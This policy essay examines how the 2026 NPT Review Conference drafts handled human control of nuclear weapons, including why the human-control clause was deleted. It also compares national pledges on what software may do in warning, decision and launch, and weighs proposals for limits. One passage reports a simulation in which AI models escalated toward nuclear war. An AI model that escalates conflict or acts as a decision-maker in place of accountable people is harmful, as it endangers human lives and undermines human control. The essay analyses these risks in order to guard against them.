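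The vote is hardest to reconcile with what France, the United Kingdom and the United States said they wanted in 2022, when they offered their list of practices, including human control, for the Review Conference to endorse. Three years later they voted against a Mexican text that took note of their promise and urged other states to make similar declarations. They seem to want other governments to approve of their policy without gaining any say in what it requires. That position is compatible with the pledge's wording, which refers to "sovereign decisions", but it makes the pledge less useful as a basis for a common standard.

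Russia's position is harder to defend. In October 2025 its delegate dismissed any commitment on human control as speculative until states agreed on definitions. By the following spring, with no definitions agreed, Russia had told the NPT's parties that human judgment plays a decisive role in its nuclear forces. Even if Russia was only describing its own practice, paragraph 2 of the resolution it opposed had called for much the same thing, a published national policy that each state would write for itself.

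## How did a human-control clause enter the 2026 drafts, and why was it deleted?

The president of the 2026 Review Conference, Vietnam's UN ambassador Do Hung Viet, included a call for human control of nuclear weapons in his first draft of the outcome, on 6 May. He kept the clause in two revisions and made it firmer, then left it out of the third, which delegations received on 21 May. The conference failed the next evening, mainly because of a paragraph on Iran.

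It is harder to establish who wanted the clause removed, because the negotiations had moved to closed meetings on 19 May. Some evidence suggests that Russia objected, but it does not show that Russia was the only state to object.

### The president's early draft

In 2022, delegations saw a full draft only in the last week. In 2026, Viet circulated his on the tenth day of a conference that ran from 27 April to 22 May. He called it the "zero draft", a name Elbahtimy interprets as a hedge against strong early reactions and a signal that more versions would follow. The draft was short by NPT standards, with 16 preambular paragraphs setting out shared premises and 91 operative paragraphs containing the conference's judgements and requests.

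The president wrote the zero draft, so the human-control clause did not need a state to sponsor it. Unlike the 2022 pledge, the clause came from a neutral chair, and any state that disliked it would have to ask him to remove it.

Viet probably considered the human-control clause one of the safer disarmament items to include. The African Group, South Korea and the Stockholm Initiative had asked for human control in 2025, and each of the five nuclear-weapon states had endorsed it in some form by then.

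The clause called for "the effective maintenance of human control over nuclear weapons at all times", according to the Arms Control Association's *Crosswinds Swirl Around 11th NPT RevCon in Week Two* (2026). The words "at all times" also appear, perhaps by coincidence, in Britain's 2022 defence AI strategy, but not in the 2022 pledge. Viet chose a broad standard that covered the weapons themselves and was not limited to "critical" actions.

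### The clause in each draft

Viet refers to four versions of the draft in the United Nations account of the closing meeting, while Flatoff and Kimball (2026) count five in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, probably because they include the zero draft. The last draft has two document symbols, CRP.2/Rev.4 and CRP.4, which slides by the Japanese scholar Yamada (2026), *ＮＰＴ再検討会議の現状と課題*, list as the same document. The draft is dated 21 May, but delegations received it on 22 May.

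| Draft | Date | Paragraph | Human control | Technology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero draft (CRP.2) | 6 May | 61 | "Effective maintenance" of control over nuclear weapons at all times | Measures to reduce risks from emerging technologies |
| Rev.1 | 13 May | 60 | Kept, apparently reworded to cover decisions on use | Adds "in particular artificial intelligence" |
| Rev.2 | 17 May | 59 | "Full and effective maintenance at all times" | Still seeks to reduce risks from AI |
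| Rev.3 | 21 May | None | None | "Discussions on risks and benefits" of emerging technologies |
| Last text (Rev.4, also CRP.4) | 22 May | 5 (technology only) | None | Same as Rev.3 |

The paragraph numbers for the zero draft and Rev.2 come from two unsigned comparisons, both titled *NPT 2026 Draft Outcome Document* (2026) and marked as user-generated and unverified. The numbers are probably right, because the comparisons match the passages that Yamada and the Arms Control Association quote from the same drafts, and the association separately confirms paragraph 60 for Rev.1.

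#### Rev.1 and Rev.2

The Arms Control Association's *Into the Final Week* reports that Viet singled out AI among the emerging technologies in paragraph 60 because several states had criticized the zero draft and wanted stronger, more specific language on AI in nuclear command systems. The zero draft had given other examples of danger, including interference with command systems and the "entanglement" of conventional and nuclear forces. Entanglement can arise when both forces depend on the same bases, sensors or networks, so that an attack on one looks like an attack on the other.

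According to the first comparison, Viet also changed what people were supposed to control. In the comparison's version of Rev.1, the conference calls for "human control and involvement over decisions to employ nuclear weapons" and welcomes the nuclear-weapon states' statements to this effect. The wording needs checking against the official draft, but it is consistent with the Arms Control Association's report that several delegations had asked for a requirement about decisions on use.

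If the comparison is accurate, Viet had moved the wording much closer to the 2022 pledge. "Control and involvement" comes from the pledge, and "employ" matches its "employment". France, the United Kingdom and the United States would have found it awkward to reject their own words, particularly in a sentence that thanked them for the pledge. The new version was also narrower, since it applied to decisions and no longer to the weapons themselves.

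Viet circulated Rev.2 on the evening of Sunday 17 May. It called for "full and effective maintenance at all times of human control" (Elbahtimy 2026, *One Day To Go*). The word "full" was new. It slightly strengthened the clause and recalled the "full and meaningful" control that the African Group had demanded a year earlier.

The second comparison, also titled *NPT 2026 Draft Outcome Document* (2026), shows that Rev.2 also added a call to make the most of emerging technologies' potential benefits for disarmament and non-proliferation. This would have partly met the objection of France, the United Kingdom and the United States to the 2025 General Assembly resolution.

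#### Rev.3 and the last text

In Rev.3, Viet removed the human-control clause and every mention of AI. The only remaining reference to military technology was in a list of risk-reduction topics, which included discussing the "risks and benefits associated with emerging technologies". Elbahtimy calls this phrase generic.

Viet also weakened the rest of the passage on risk reduction. Rev.2 urged the nuclear-weapon states to "agree to measures necessary to prevent nuclear war" and listed steps such as keeping forces at the lowest feasible level of alert. Rev.3 called on them only to "explore voluntary measures" and added that there were "no one-size-fits-all measures".

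The last text kept this approach. In Yamada's Japanese translation of paragraph 5, the five would consider voluntary measures, without prejudice to national security. Discussions on emerging technologies were one of about a dozen examples of what these measures "could include". The five could therefore have complied without discussing AI.

Paragraph 5 is weaker than the 2022 draft, which was nearly adopted. That draft would have committed the five nuclear-weapon states to a dialogue on emerging technologies, and it included an item on giving leaders more time to decide. Yet the 2026 conference had begun with a much stronger text on human control than any the 2022 conference considered.

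### Support for the clause

The Arms Control Association reports that "many states" supported the zero draft's language on human control, and that the main criticism was that the draft did too little about AI in nuclear command. The association does not name the supporters or the critics in its reports on the second and third weeks, so it is unclear whether the governments that had asked for human control in 2025 also led the effort in 2026.

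Its reports do name many delegations that objected to other parts of the disarmament section. After Rev.1 appeared, China criticised a call for the five nuclear-weapon states to make future arms control multilateral. France and Russia disliked the new emphasis on urgency. The United States and Russia opposed a paragraph asking the five to promise not to use nuclear weapons first, and France and the United States rejected even a factual mention of the treaty banning nuclear weapons.

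The association mentions no objection to the human-control clause, by these states or anyone else. The reports are summaries and could have missed one, but they covered both the nuclear-weapon states and the AI language closely, so they would probably have recorded a government's forceful attack on the clause in open session. The revisions also suggest there was no such attack, since Viet strengthened the clause between 6 and 17 May while cutting or softening others that had been criticized. The no-first-use paragraph, for example, was already gone from Rev.2, according to Yamada.

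### The move to closed talks

On Monday 18 May, Viet opened the full conference's negotiation of Rev.2. He told delegates that he would not convene the drafting committee because no one had been willing to chair it, or at least no one had nominated a chair, and proposed going through the text in order instead. According to an automatic transcript from the United Nations (2026), Russia proposed a change to the first preambular paragraph because it did not accept that the treaty established a "disarmament regime". China supported Russia and suggested another addition, while Mexico and the Philippines preferred the president's version.

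In the afternoon, delegates argued at length about whether a paragraph on peaceful nuclear energy should mention other articles of the treaty, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference of the Parties to the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation* (2026), another automatic transcript. Egypt pointed out that the paragraph repeated the treaty's own text. Elbahtimy reports that two full sessions ended before delegates had finished the preamble, so this reading of Rev.2 did not reach the human-control clause in operative paragraph 59.

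China's delegate, who was still waiting for instructions from Beijing, had said more generally that morning that reaching agreement seemed to require everyone to delete things from the text. Rev.3 then cut the operative paragraphs from 93 in Rev.2 to 45, and the preambular paragraphs from 19 to 7.

Viet moved the talks into private session on Tuesday 19 May. He excluded non-governmental observers and representatives of international organisations, and the UN stopped broadcasting the meetings. The clause was still in the text at that point, but Viet had removed it by the time Rev.3 appeared early on Thursday. There is no public record of who said what during that period.

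Delegations that wanted the clause back had little opportunity to say so. Reaching Critical Will's *A Distinct Lack of Urgency as the World Burns* (2026) reports that on Thursday morning Viet asked states to decide whether they could accept the document as a whole, rather than try to improve individual paragraphs. He remained available for private consultations, but a government that asked him to restore the human-control clause would have invited others to ask for the return of clauses they had lost.

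### Did Russia alone object?

*The Bomb Wins Again* (Rauf, 2026) gives the most specific explanation. Rauf, who circulated a comparison of the last two drafts to diplomats in Vienna, writes that Russia "alone had opposed" the language on AI in nuclear command in earlier drafts, and that it blocked the language's inclusion by insisting on wording "so hedged as to be meaningless".

This is plausible because none of the quoted versions of the clause defined human control, so Russia could have repeated its objection to the General Assembly resolution. The last text left human control out, and according to Rauf, Russia praised it in the closing meeting as "a serious compromise reflecting a delicate and well-calibrated balance".

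Viet also accepted other changes Russia wanted. Rauf reports that Russia objected to "total elimination" of nuclear arsenals and preferred "ultimate and complete elimination". Yamada's translation of the last text uses Russia's preferred phrase in paragraphs 4 and 5. Flatoff and Kimball report that in the final round Viet dropped paragraphs on North Korea and the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant, "apparently due to Russian objections". If Russia did object firmly to the human-control clause, Viet would have had good reason to remove it.

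Rauf's account has problems, though. He does not quote a Russian statement in either passage about AI, so it is unclear whether Russia rejected any reference to human control or only the wording on AI. He also claims that Russia blocked the language in earlier drafts, but Rev.1 and Rev.2 both contained it. Finally, he lists the deletion among the changes that led to the final version of 22 May, but Elbahtimy's analysis of Rev.3 shows that the language was already gone on 21 May.

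The word "alone" is the weakest part of the claim. According to Rauf, Russia pushed to narrow a statement about the catastrophic consequences of "any use of nuclear weapons" to those of "nuclear war". The Arms Control Association and Yamada both report that the United States also disputed that every use would be catastrophic. So a change that Russia demanded could have other supporters, who might have been happy to let Russia take the blame. Elbahtimy expected that removing the human-control clause would ease objections from "states" reluctant to accept limits on military AI. He uses the plural but does not name them.

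### Did the five nuclear-weapon states act together?

Flatoff and Kimball support a broader explanation, writing that the five "worked together to methodically eliminate" specific commitments from the draft. Rauf quotes a remark by Reaching Critical Will that the last text read as if the nuclear-armed states had written it.

There is little evidence of joint action against human control in particular. Flatoff and Kimball describe commitments to reduce the number of nuclear weapons and their importance in military policy, and a promise of human control does neither. The United States and France had also just repeated their promises of human control in their national reports.

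However, these three governments do not seem to have fought for the clause. During the conference they issued a joint statement on reducing nuclear risks. Accounts by Yamada and by Flatoff and Kimball quote its proposals for talks among the five on strategic stability, for notifying each other of missile and space launches, and for better monitoring of nuclear tests. Neither account reports anything in the statement about human control.

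The closing speeches give the same impression. The American delegate said that the United States had been "prepared to join" the last text, which contained no human-control clause. In the remarks Yamada quotes, the United States said the conference's clearest achievement was the agreement among the five nuclear-weapon states to engage with each other. France welcomed the five states' commitments to begin a substantive dialogue and to consider risk-reduction measures that could contribute to disarmament, and it promised to pursue both as the next chair of their forum. Neither government expressed regret in these passages about the removal of the human-control clause.

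In 2022, France, the United Kingdom and the United States wanted other states to endorse their practice. Four years later, a conference president offered them something very like that endorsement, and they accepted its deletion. They may have considered this a minor concession for a text they could agree to. They may also have preferred, as in the General Assembly vote, a promise that they could interpret themselves.

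It is also possible that no state made the clause a condition. Viet cut more than half of the operative paragraphs between Rev.2 and Rev.3, including much that was popular, such as a call for the United States and Russia to keep to the limits of their expired New START treaty on strategic weapons. But brevity does not fully explain the change, since Viet found room in the new list for a phrase about emerging technologies, and "human control" would have added two words. He probably left it out because he expected at least one government to object.

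In Elbahtimy's reading of Rev.3, many of the deletions seemed designed to head off objections from the five nuclear-armed states. In return, the other states would get a formal decision that the five must answer questions about their national reports. On this view, human control was one of several things that Viet gave up to make a bargain possible. Russia is the most likely source of the pressure, because it is the only state named in these accounts as opposing the language. The other four may not have needed to object.

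### Paragraph 15 and the end of the conference

The dispute that ended the conference began with its first draft. Israel and the United States had bombed Iranian nuclear facilities that were under international safeguards in June 2025, and attacked Iran again from late February 2026. In the zero draft, Viet tried to cover both sides by including concerns about Iran's failure to meet its safeguards obligations and, in a separate paragraph, noting "grave concerns" about the attacks.

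Iran objected to being singled out by name, and the United States objected to the paragraph on the attacks. Viet removed that paragraph from Rev.1 and softened the one on Iran's programme. Iran still refused any text that named its programme as a concern, and it also complained that the draft no longer mentioned the attacks.

In Rev.3 Viet tried the shorter and blunter wording "Iran can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". This added little to Iran's existing obligations under the treaty. But the text gave no other non-nuclear-weapon state such a warning, and the US delegation had made a very similar statement its priority from the first day. In the last version, Viet put all of paragraph 15, which included the sentence, in square brackets, the usual sign that delegations have not agreed on the wording.

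Viet spent Friday 22 May in consultations. Diplomats told Flatoff and Kimball anonymously that the United States insisted on keeping the language about Iran and that Iran refused to accept it. That evening Viet announced that there was no consensus and did not ask the conference to adopt the text. "No one [state] blocked consensus because I realized there was not consensus," he told reporters, adding that he had wanted to remain neutral.

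Viet's decision makes the 2026 failure harder to attribute than the 2022 one, when Russia openly blocked the draft, because no state had to reject the 2026 text. Some delegations thanked Viet for sparing them a confrontation, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Let Us Not Await the Ashes* (2026). The American delegate nevertheless accused Iran of "holding Treaty members hostage", while the Iranian delegate accused the United States of misusing the conference to distort the facts about Iran's nuclear programme.

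Paragraph 15 was the main obstacle but perhaps not the only one. Viet called it "a very important reason" and said more than one section caused difficulties. Several European states, Japan and South Korea were very unhappy about the late deletions on Zaporizhzhia and North Korea. Many states without nuclear weapons were displeased that the text did not commit the five nuclear-weapon states to resuming arms control negotiations.

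Sethi and Samudra (2026) observe in *The NPT's Ownership Crisis* that people "quickly pinned" the failure on the single paragraph about Iran. Viet never put the text to the conference, so it is impossible to know whether another delegation would have objected if Iran and the United States had settled their dispute. Flatoff, Liang and Clarke (2026) report in *NPT Review Conference Falls at Last Hurdle* that by 2 June Viet was calling the failure "not surprising".

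The United States then tried to save part of the document by proposing that the conference adopt paragraphs 37 to 43, on the review process, as a separate decision. Japan agreed, but Russia, China and Iran opposed it. China argued that the conference could not pick one piece out of a package. Viet concluded that there was no consensus on this either.

### What the failure cost

Viet removed the human-control clause a day and a half before the conference failed, and none of the reports on the final day describes an attempt to restore it. The conference might have adopted an outcome document if Iran and the United States had agreed on paragraph 15, but that document would not have included the clause.

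In 2022, the promise of a dialogue on emerging technologies failed only because the NPT's parties did not adopt the document as a whole. The 2026 human-control clause, by contrast, was dropped during the negotiations. The Iran dispute prevented the parties from agreeing on an outcome in 2026, but it does not explain why the last draft omitted human control.

An adopted text could even have made the clause harder to revive. It would have been a recent consensus document that dealt with military technology without mentioning human control, and a state opposed to the clause could have cited it as the agreed position until 2031. To avoid a similar problem with the failed draft, the six-member New Agenda Coalition said in its closing statement, which Yamada quotes, that it would not treat the draft's disarmament passages as a new standard.

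But the supporters of human control did lose one practical opportunity because of the failure. Under Rev.3, each of the five nuclear-weapon states would have had its own session on its national report at the next Review Conference, in front of all the parties, and the UN's disarmament office would have collected questions in advance. In the last text, Viet moved these discussions into closed meetings, which Rauf thought defeated their purpose.

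Even in private, other governments could have asked the United States what it means by a human "in the loop", or Russia which decisions people make if they have only a "decisive role". The five nuclear-weapon states could have answered vaguely, but they would have had to do so in front of the other parties. Without that decision, the next scheduled chance to raise the matter is the first preparatory session for the 2031 conference, which opens in Vienna on 10 July 2028.

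## What would the different wordings allow a machine to do?

Suppose a state's satellites detect what look like incoming missiles. Software merges the satellite data with radar data, estimates how likely it is that the attack is real, ranks the possible responses and drafts an order for each. A leader then decides what to do, and crews carry out the order. People could check every step or leave some entirely to the software.

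The table shows whether a state would be acting against each of five texts if software performed one step, nobody checked its output, and people did the rest. The texts are the 2022 pledge by France, the United Kingdom and the United States; the American and Russian national reports of 2026; the 2024 statement by Presidents Biden and Xi; and the human-control clause in Rev.2, the second revision of the 2026 draft outcome.

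| What software does alone | 2022 pledge | US report, 2026 | Biden–Xi, 2024 | Russian report, 2026 | Rev.2 clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merges the sensor data | If "critical" | Probably not | No | No | No |
| Declares the attack real | Probably | Unclear | No | Unclear | Unclear |
| Ranks the responses | If "critical" | Unclear | No | Probably not | Unclear |
| Drafts the orders | Probably not | Probably not | No | No | No |
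| Launches unless the leader objects | Probably | Yes | Unclear | Unclear | Probably |
| Launches with no chance to object | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sends and carries out the leader's order | Yes | Yes | No | Unclear | Probably not |

These answers are interpretations, because governments have published very little about how they read their own words. The Rev.2 column is the least certain, because the only source for the clause's reference to "decisions to employ nuclear weapons" is the unverified comparison, *NPT 2026 Draft Outcome Document*.

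### The decision to launch

All five texts rule out a system that launches nuclear weapons by itself when nobody can stop it. The 2022 pledge does not mention the decision to launch, but it reserves carrying out that decision for people, so it also rules out a machine that both decides and fires.

The texts differ more over a system that launches after a countdown unless the leader objects, an arrangement known as having a human "on the loop". The American report clearly excludes it, because a human "in the loop" has to approve an action before it happens. The Biden–Xi statement requires only "human control", and governments disagree on what that means. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, a 2025 report by Su, Wan and colleagues for the Swedish institute SIPRI, notes that one country may equate human control with a human in the loop and another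 with a human on the loop.

They also report that in the talks on autonomous conventional weapons, states generally measure control by the ability to intervene. By that measure, a leader who can stop the countdown controls it, even though a broken telephone line or a moment's confusion would be enough to prevent the leader from stopping it and start a nuclear war. China's position matters most here, since the 2024 statement is its only promise of human control that explicitly concerns nuclear weapons. Saalman (2026), in *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems*, finds that China's definition of "human control" remains unclear.

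The 2022 pledge and the Rev.2 clause are somewhat stronger because they add "involvement". A leader who fails to press a veto button in time has not been involved in any ordinary sense. Under the Russian wording, a state could argue that a veto gives people a "decisive role".

A leader might also give the order in advance, for example by instructing the system in peacetime to retaliate if it detects nuclear explosions in the capital. A state could then claim to have respected the Biden–Xi statement because a human had made the decision, years earlier. That claim would be much harder to make under the American report, which applies "in all cases", or under Rev.2, which applies "at all times". It would fail under the 2022 pledge, because nobody would control the actions that carried out the decision.

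Russia's statements have become firmer. Su and colleagues quote a December 2024 interview in which the commander of Russia's land-based missile forces said that replacing a human in the decision to use nuclear weapons was "currently impractical". He explained that the military had not yet fully studied the AI it was introducing even for routine tasks. The word "currently" left open the possibility that Russia would change its position. Russia's 2026 national report, quoted in Kimball's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026), describes the country's approach as "an immutable constant" despite technological progress. But Russia has not defined the "decisive role" for people that it promises to keep.

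### Carrying out the order

Once the leader orders a launch, software could in principle send the order, confirm that it is authentic and fire the missiles without a crew. The Biden–Xi statement would allow this because it covers only the decision, whereas the 2022 pledge and the American report would not because they also cover "executing" it. The difference matters for safety because crews are the last people who could notice that an order makes no sense.

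Rev.2 probably would not have required crews either, because the president had apparently narrowed the clause from the weapons to decisions on their use. The change may have been unintended, since he could have listed both.

Having a machine draft the orders is less sensitive, provided that somebody reads the draft before it goes out. Cold War command systems already used rule-based programs, which follow instructions written in advance, for targeting and for the logistics of launch orders, according to Saltini (2025) in *Assessing the implications of integrating AI in nuclear decision-making systems*, a brief for the European Leadership Network. The three governments described their 2022 pledge as "consistent with long-standing policy", so they can hardly have meant to forbid this kind of help.

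The United States promises to keep a human in the loop for decisions to "terminate" nuclear use as well as to start it. If a leader ordered a launch because of a false alarm, and software correctly detected that the radar data were faulty before the crews acted, the software should still not cancel the order on its own.

The wording could matter for future safety devices. Su and colleagues suggest that a shutdown mechanism, like the one AI companies discussed at a 2024 summit in Seoul, could serve as a fail-safe in nuclear systems. If the mechanism could act without human approval, the United States might have to reword its promise. Kimball's alternative avoids this problem by using automatic "tripwires" to block any step towards nuclear use until a person approves it.

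### Why "informing" matters

Before the leader decides, software may already have selected the data, classified the attack as real and ranked one response first, and so determined most of what the leader believes. The Biden–Xi statement does not cover these steps, but the 2022 pledge does because it extends to actions "critical to informing" the decision.

Each government can interpret "critical" for itself. It could treat merging the data as routine, and could argue that ranking the responses is not critical because the leader can ask for other options. It would struggle to argue that declaring the attack real is not critical, since the whole decision depends on it. Su and colleagues conclude that neither nuclear-armed nor non-nuclear-armed states have fully explained which actions must stay under human control.

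"Informing" could also cover work done in peacetime. In the United States, according to Su and colleagues, Strategic Command and the regional commanders nominate, check and select the targets for nuclear weapons, and the defence secretary approves the plans. The options that the software ranks during the attack come from this work. If software had chosen the targets years earlier, a leader could follow every procedure in the crisis and still pick from a list that no person had properly examined. Each state would again judge for itself whether target selection is "critical to informing" a later decision.

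The American report leaves out "critical", so it might require a person at every step that informs the President, or at only one. The United States cannot plausibly have meant the stricter reading, which would require someone to approve each radar signal. Saltini notes that early-warning systems already had some automation during the Cold War, with people responsible for assessing the results. On the looser reading, an officer who reviewed the ranked options might satisfy the American wording even if software alone had classified the attack as real. Under either reading, the United States would break its commitment if software did everything up to the President's decision.

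The Russian and Rev.2 texts do not mention informing, but they may cover some of it indirectly. Rev.2 called for "full and effective" control over decisions, and a leader who acts on a false report that nobody has checked arguably does not have effective control. Russia says human "judgment" is decisive. Its nuclear doctrine of November 2024, as summarised by Su and colleagues, refers to receiving data on missile launches and to judging how serious a conventional threat is. If software made those judgments, people's role would be decisive only formally. Both arguments are reasonable, but a government that wanted to automate the assessment could reject them without contradicting the wording of either text.

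Some dangers fall outside all five texts. If the software recommended a conventional strike on the attacker's radars, the leader might accept because it seemed less drastic, and the other side might mistake the strike for the start of a nuclear attack. The United States asks only for "appropriate" human judgment over conventional force, a lower standard than it applies to nuclear weapons. Saalman points out that this complicates matters for weapons that can carry either kind of warhead, because the standard depends on which kind is loaded.

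Another gap concerns intelligence systems outside nuclear command. Suppose that morning a separate AI program had wrongly reported that the other state was moving its mobile missiles out of their bases. The warning software, or the officers using it, would then be more likely to believe the alarm. Saltini warns that errors and manipulated data can spread from outside systems into nuclear decisions. The 2022 pledge might cover the earlier report if it was critical to the decision, but that might become clear only afterwards.

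### What a confidence estimate leaves out

Declaring an attack real involves a political judgment that the leader may never see. Suppose, for example, that a warning system detects 99 per cent of real attacks and gives a false alarm on one in every thousand days without an attack. If real attacks come on one day in 10,000, a million days will include 100 attacks, of which the system will detect 99. It will also give about 1,000 false alarms, so only about 9 per cent of its alarms will be genuine.

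Now suppose relations are so bad that an attack comes on one day in 100. Over the same million days, the same system will detect 9,900 attacks and give 990 false alarms, so about 91 per cent of its alarms will be genuine. The only change is the assumed likelihood of an attack before the alarm sounded.

There is no good way to calculate that likelihood from past events. Su and colleagues describe a widespread concern that there have been too few nuclear crises to train AI systems properly. Somebody therefore has to choose the figure, or the software has to derive it from other evidence. A leader who sees "91 per cent" on the screen is relying on an assumption about the enemy's intentions that an engineer may have set years earlier. A leader who thinks war very unlikely should discount the result heavily, but can do so only if someone has explained how the system arrived at it.

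Setting this assumption would probably count as an action "critical to informing" a nuclear decision. Keeping a person in the loop when the alarm sounds may not be enough, because the most important human choice might have been made long before.

### Can a leader really check the machine?

The main objection to all these texts is that a person may formally approve a launch while relying on output they cannot check in time. In the example, the leader sees a confidence figure, a map and a recommended response. The leader may have no chance to examine the original data and probably could not interpret them anyway.

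The time a country has to react to an incoming missile varies widely. In May 2025 India fired cruise missiles at targets in Pakistan, including an air base near Pakistan's nuclear command centres. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister later said the country had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether an incoming missile carried a nuclear warhead. Su and colleagues, who report this, add that the greater distances between the United States and China or Russia usually allow more time. But a retired Chinese missile officer they quote put his country's nuclear reaction time at "within a few minutes".

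AI could ease this pressure by processing the warning faster, which would give the leader longer to think. The benefit disappears if the armed forces use the saved time to respond sooner, or if the software produces more material than people can review. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) summarises a February 2026 meeting of more than 60 specialists, where one speaker argued that delay itself can calm a crisis because it gives diplomats time to talk.

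#### Automation bias

Even a leader who has time to question the software might not do so because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's output without enough scrutiny. Su and colleagues describe operators who gradually come to mistake a machine's suggestions for their own judgment. Saltini adds that too little trust is also dangerous, since an officer who has seen many false alarms may dismiss a real warning. Both problems can lead people to make bad decisions even when the software works as designed.

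Evidence from real nuclear operations is scarce, and in the best-known case a human overruled the machine. In 1983 the Soviet Union's partly automated warning system wrongly reported an American missile attack, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it to be a false alarm. Petrov is often cited as proof of the value of human control. He was assessing a warning, not deciding whether to launch, so the Biden–Xi statement would allow a state to replace him with software, though the 2022 pledge probably would not.

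A more recent case supports the worry about bias. Saltini cites press reports that Israeli personnel served as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender, an AI system that identified suspected members of Hamas as targets. If the reports are accurate, a human was in the loop but made little difference. But the personnel were making repeated decisions about individuals, and routine encourages people to stop checking. A nuclear alarm would be rare and terrifying, which might make people either more careful or more eager for a clear answer from a machine.

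Saltini also describes a simulation in which researchers gave five AI models roles in a conflict. The models tended to escalate, and one model's explanation for moving towards nuclear war was "I just want to have peace in the world". This is a reason to be careful about letting software rank the responses. It is weak evidence about current systems, because the researchers published it in January 2024 and used the models as released, without training them for the task. The simulation also didn't test whether a human leader would have followed the models' advice.

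None of these cases shows how often nuclear officers would accept a wrong assessment. A direct test would give trained crews a mix of genuine and false warnings, show the software's estimate to only half the crews, and compare how many false warnings each group accepted. The Federation of American Scientists makes a similar recommendation, that governments test people and software together in realistic conditions. The results would probably remain secret, but they would give a government a better basis for saying its people are in control.

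### The case for a narrow promise

Defenders of a simple promise can reply that it still rules out the worst arrangement, in which a false alarm could launch missiles with nobody able to intervene. All five texts exclude this. Unlike a fully automatic system, the system in the example would give somebody a chance to wonder why an enemy would attack that day, or to telephone the other capital, though that person might still fail.

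A narrow promise is also easier for states to agree on. China has accepted human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, but it has not agreed to the wider wording about informing and executing that decision. Governments can agree to the minimum now and argue about warning systems later. Su and colleagues note that no autonomous nuclear weapon system is thought to be in operation yet. States usually find it easier to give up a weapon they do not have, so there is a good case for agreeing to the minimum early.

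This reply is partly convincing. Kimball, who heads the Arms Control Association and wants much tighter limits, also calls the human-in-the-loop principle "necessary", though insufficient. But the five texts share a lower minimum than they appear to. "Control" may include a power to object, so together they do not clearly exclude a launch that goes ahead unless someone stops it. Governments could easily fix this by promising that no nuclear launch will proceed without a person's positive approval. The United States already accepts that principle, and the promise would not require any government to describe its warning systems.

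The objection about dependence on machines is strongest against governments that treat the narrow promise as a complete answer. It is weaker against the 2022 pledge, which also applies to the information a leader receives. A government that gave its leader an assessment nobody could question would struggle to claim "human control and involvement" over a critical action. The objection is therefore partly a reason to take the 2022 wording seriously and specify what it covers.

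### What could verification show?

Saltini writes that there is "no simple way to verify" a declaration that humans have the final say. Counting weapons is much easier, because satellite photographs can show missile silos but not how work is divided between an officer and a program. Kimball, for example, argues that states could use their own intelligence to monitor a freeze on missile launchers and bombers from a distance.

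Other governments could still compare published doctrines, question officials about national reports and see whether a state trains crews for each stage of a launch. Visitors might even be able to confirm that a particular warning computer had no physical connection to the launch system, which is easier to check than millions of lines of code. Kimball proposes this separation for AI that helps with early warning.

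Inspectors could not easily rule out a second connection elsewhere, or confirm that the software they saw was the software in use. A state could change the software the day after they left. Locks that require a code to arm a weapon offer limited reassurance, because they cannot show whether a person or a program supplied the code. States also have a strong reason to refuse detailed inspections, since anyone who understands a command system well enough to verify it may also learn how to disable it.

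Saalman surveyed official documents and technical, media and industry reports on China, India and the United States. She found the unofficial reports easier to compare across the three countries than their official policies, and useful for identifying which functions use AI. But the governments differ in how much they disclose, which makes it hard to tell at which stages of a Chinese or American nuclear decision human control would apply.

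No inspection could establish how carefully a leader would think during a real attack. Exercises would give some indication, but participants usually know they are in one. Verification could therefore expose some false promises, for instance if a leak revealed an automatic launch system, but it could never fully confirm an honest one. That is a good reason to write promises about things outsiders have some chance of observing, such as physical separation, published rules and the presence of crews.

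### Proposals to make the promise specific

The SIPRI, European Leadership Network and Federation of American Scientists publications all accept that AI will have some place in nuclear operations and try to define its limits. They differ mainly in what they would regulate.

Su and colleagues would have nuclear-armed states first identify which features of AI systems they find destabilising, then consider how those risks arise in each part of nuclear command. In the example, this would mean separate rules for merging data, estimating confidence and ranking responses. They also suggest safety standards that cover a system's whole life, and reviews that look for AI failures and threats to information security. In the shorter term, they propose an international ban on autonomous nuclear weapon systems. They think the ban might have to include any platform that can carry nuclear weapons, because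 a state could otherwise avoid it by describing its system as conventional.

The ban would cover machines that deliver nuclear weapons but would do little about the software that advises a leader. For that software, Su and colleagues propose national declarations on AI strategy and hotlines for incidents that involve AI. In the example, a hotline might be their most useful proposal, because the leader could ask the supposed attacker what was happening. It would work only if the leader had time to call and some reason to believe the answer.

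Saltini proposes thresholds for the use of AI, based on a combined assessment of the system's technical qualities, its role in or near nuclear command, and the amount of human control and backup around it. Her main principle is that no AI failure should lead to a miscalculation or increase the risk of catastrophe. An image-recognition program that was the only source of a missile warning would not meet this standard. The same program might meet it if people checked its results against an independent radar and could reject them.

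This standard is hard to meet because nobody can guarantee that a complicated system will never contribute to a mistake. The backup would also have to be independent, because two programs trained on the same data could make the same error, and their agreement would make the leader more confident in a false alarm. Saltini sets no numerical thresholds and recommends more research to establish them.

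The Federation of American Scientists divides nuclear uses of AI into eight areas, from weapons research and maintenance to decision-making and the direction of forces. It addresses its recommendations to the US government, offers them for discussion and does not attribute them to the participants in its meeting. It recommends that AI have no authority to launch and that decision-support tools have closely defined tasks. Officials should be able to trace who was accountable for each action, and designers should avoid systems that automatically shorten deliberation in a crisis. Tests should cover false alarms, deception by an enemy and changes in performance over time.

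The ban on launch authority adds little to what the United States has already promised. The Federation's more original proposal concerns "function creep", the gradual movement of a tool into more sensitive work. For example, a program might start by helping analysts sort satellite images. After several years without a serious mistake, officers might begin to accept its judgment on whether an attack was real, though nobody had decided to give it that job. The Federation would require a new review, tests and authorisation before any such change. This is practical because a government could adopt the rule on its own and tell other states without revealing what the software does.

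Kimball's proposals would go further and bar armed forces from using AI-assisted software to select targets for nuclear war plans or to choose new ones after a nuclear war had begun. Nuclear-armed states would also report regularly to a standing group of government experts on the AI tools they use in nuclear command. In the example, software could still help with the warning, but it could not choose the targets on the leader's list.

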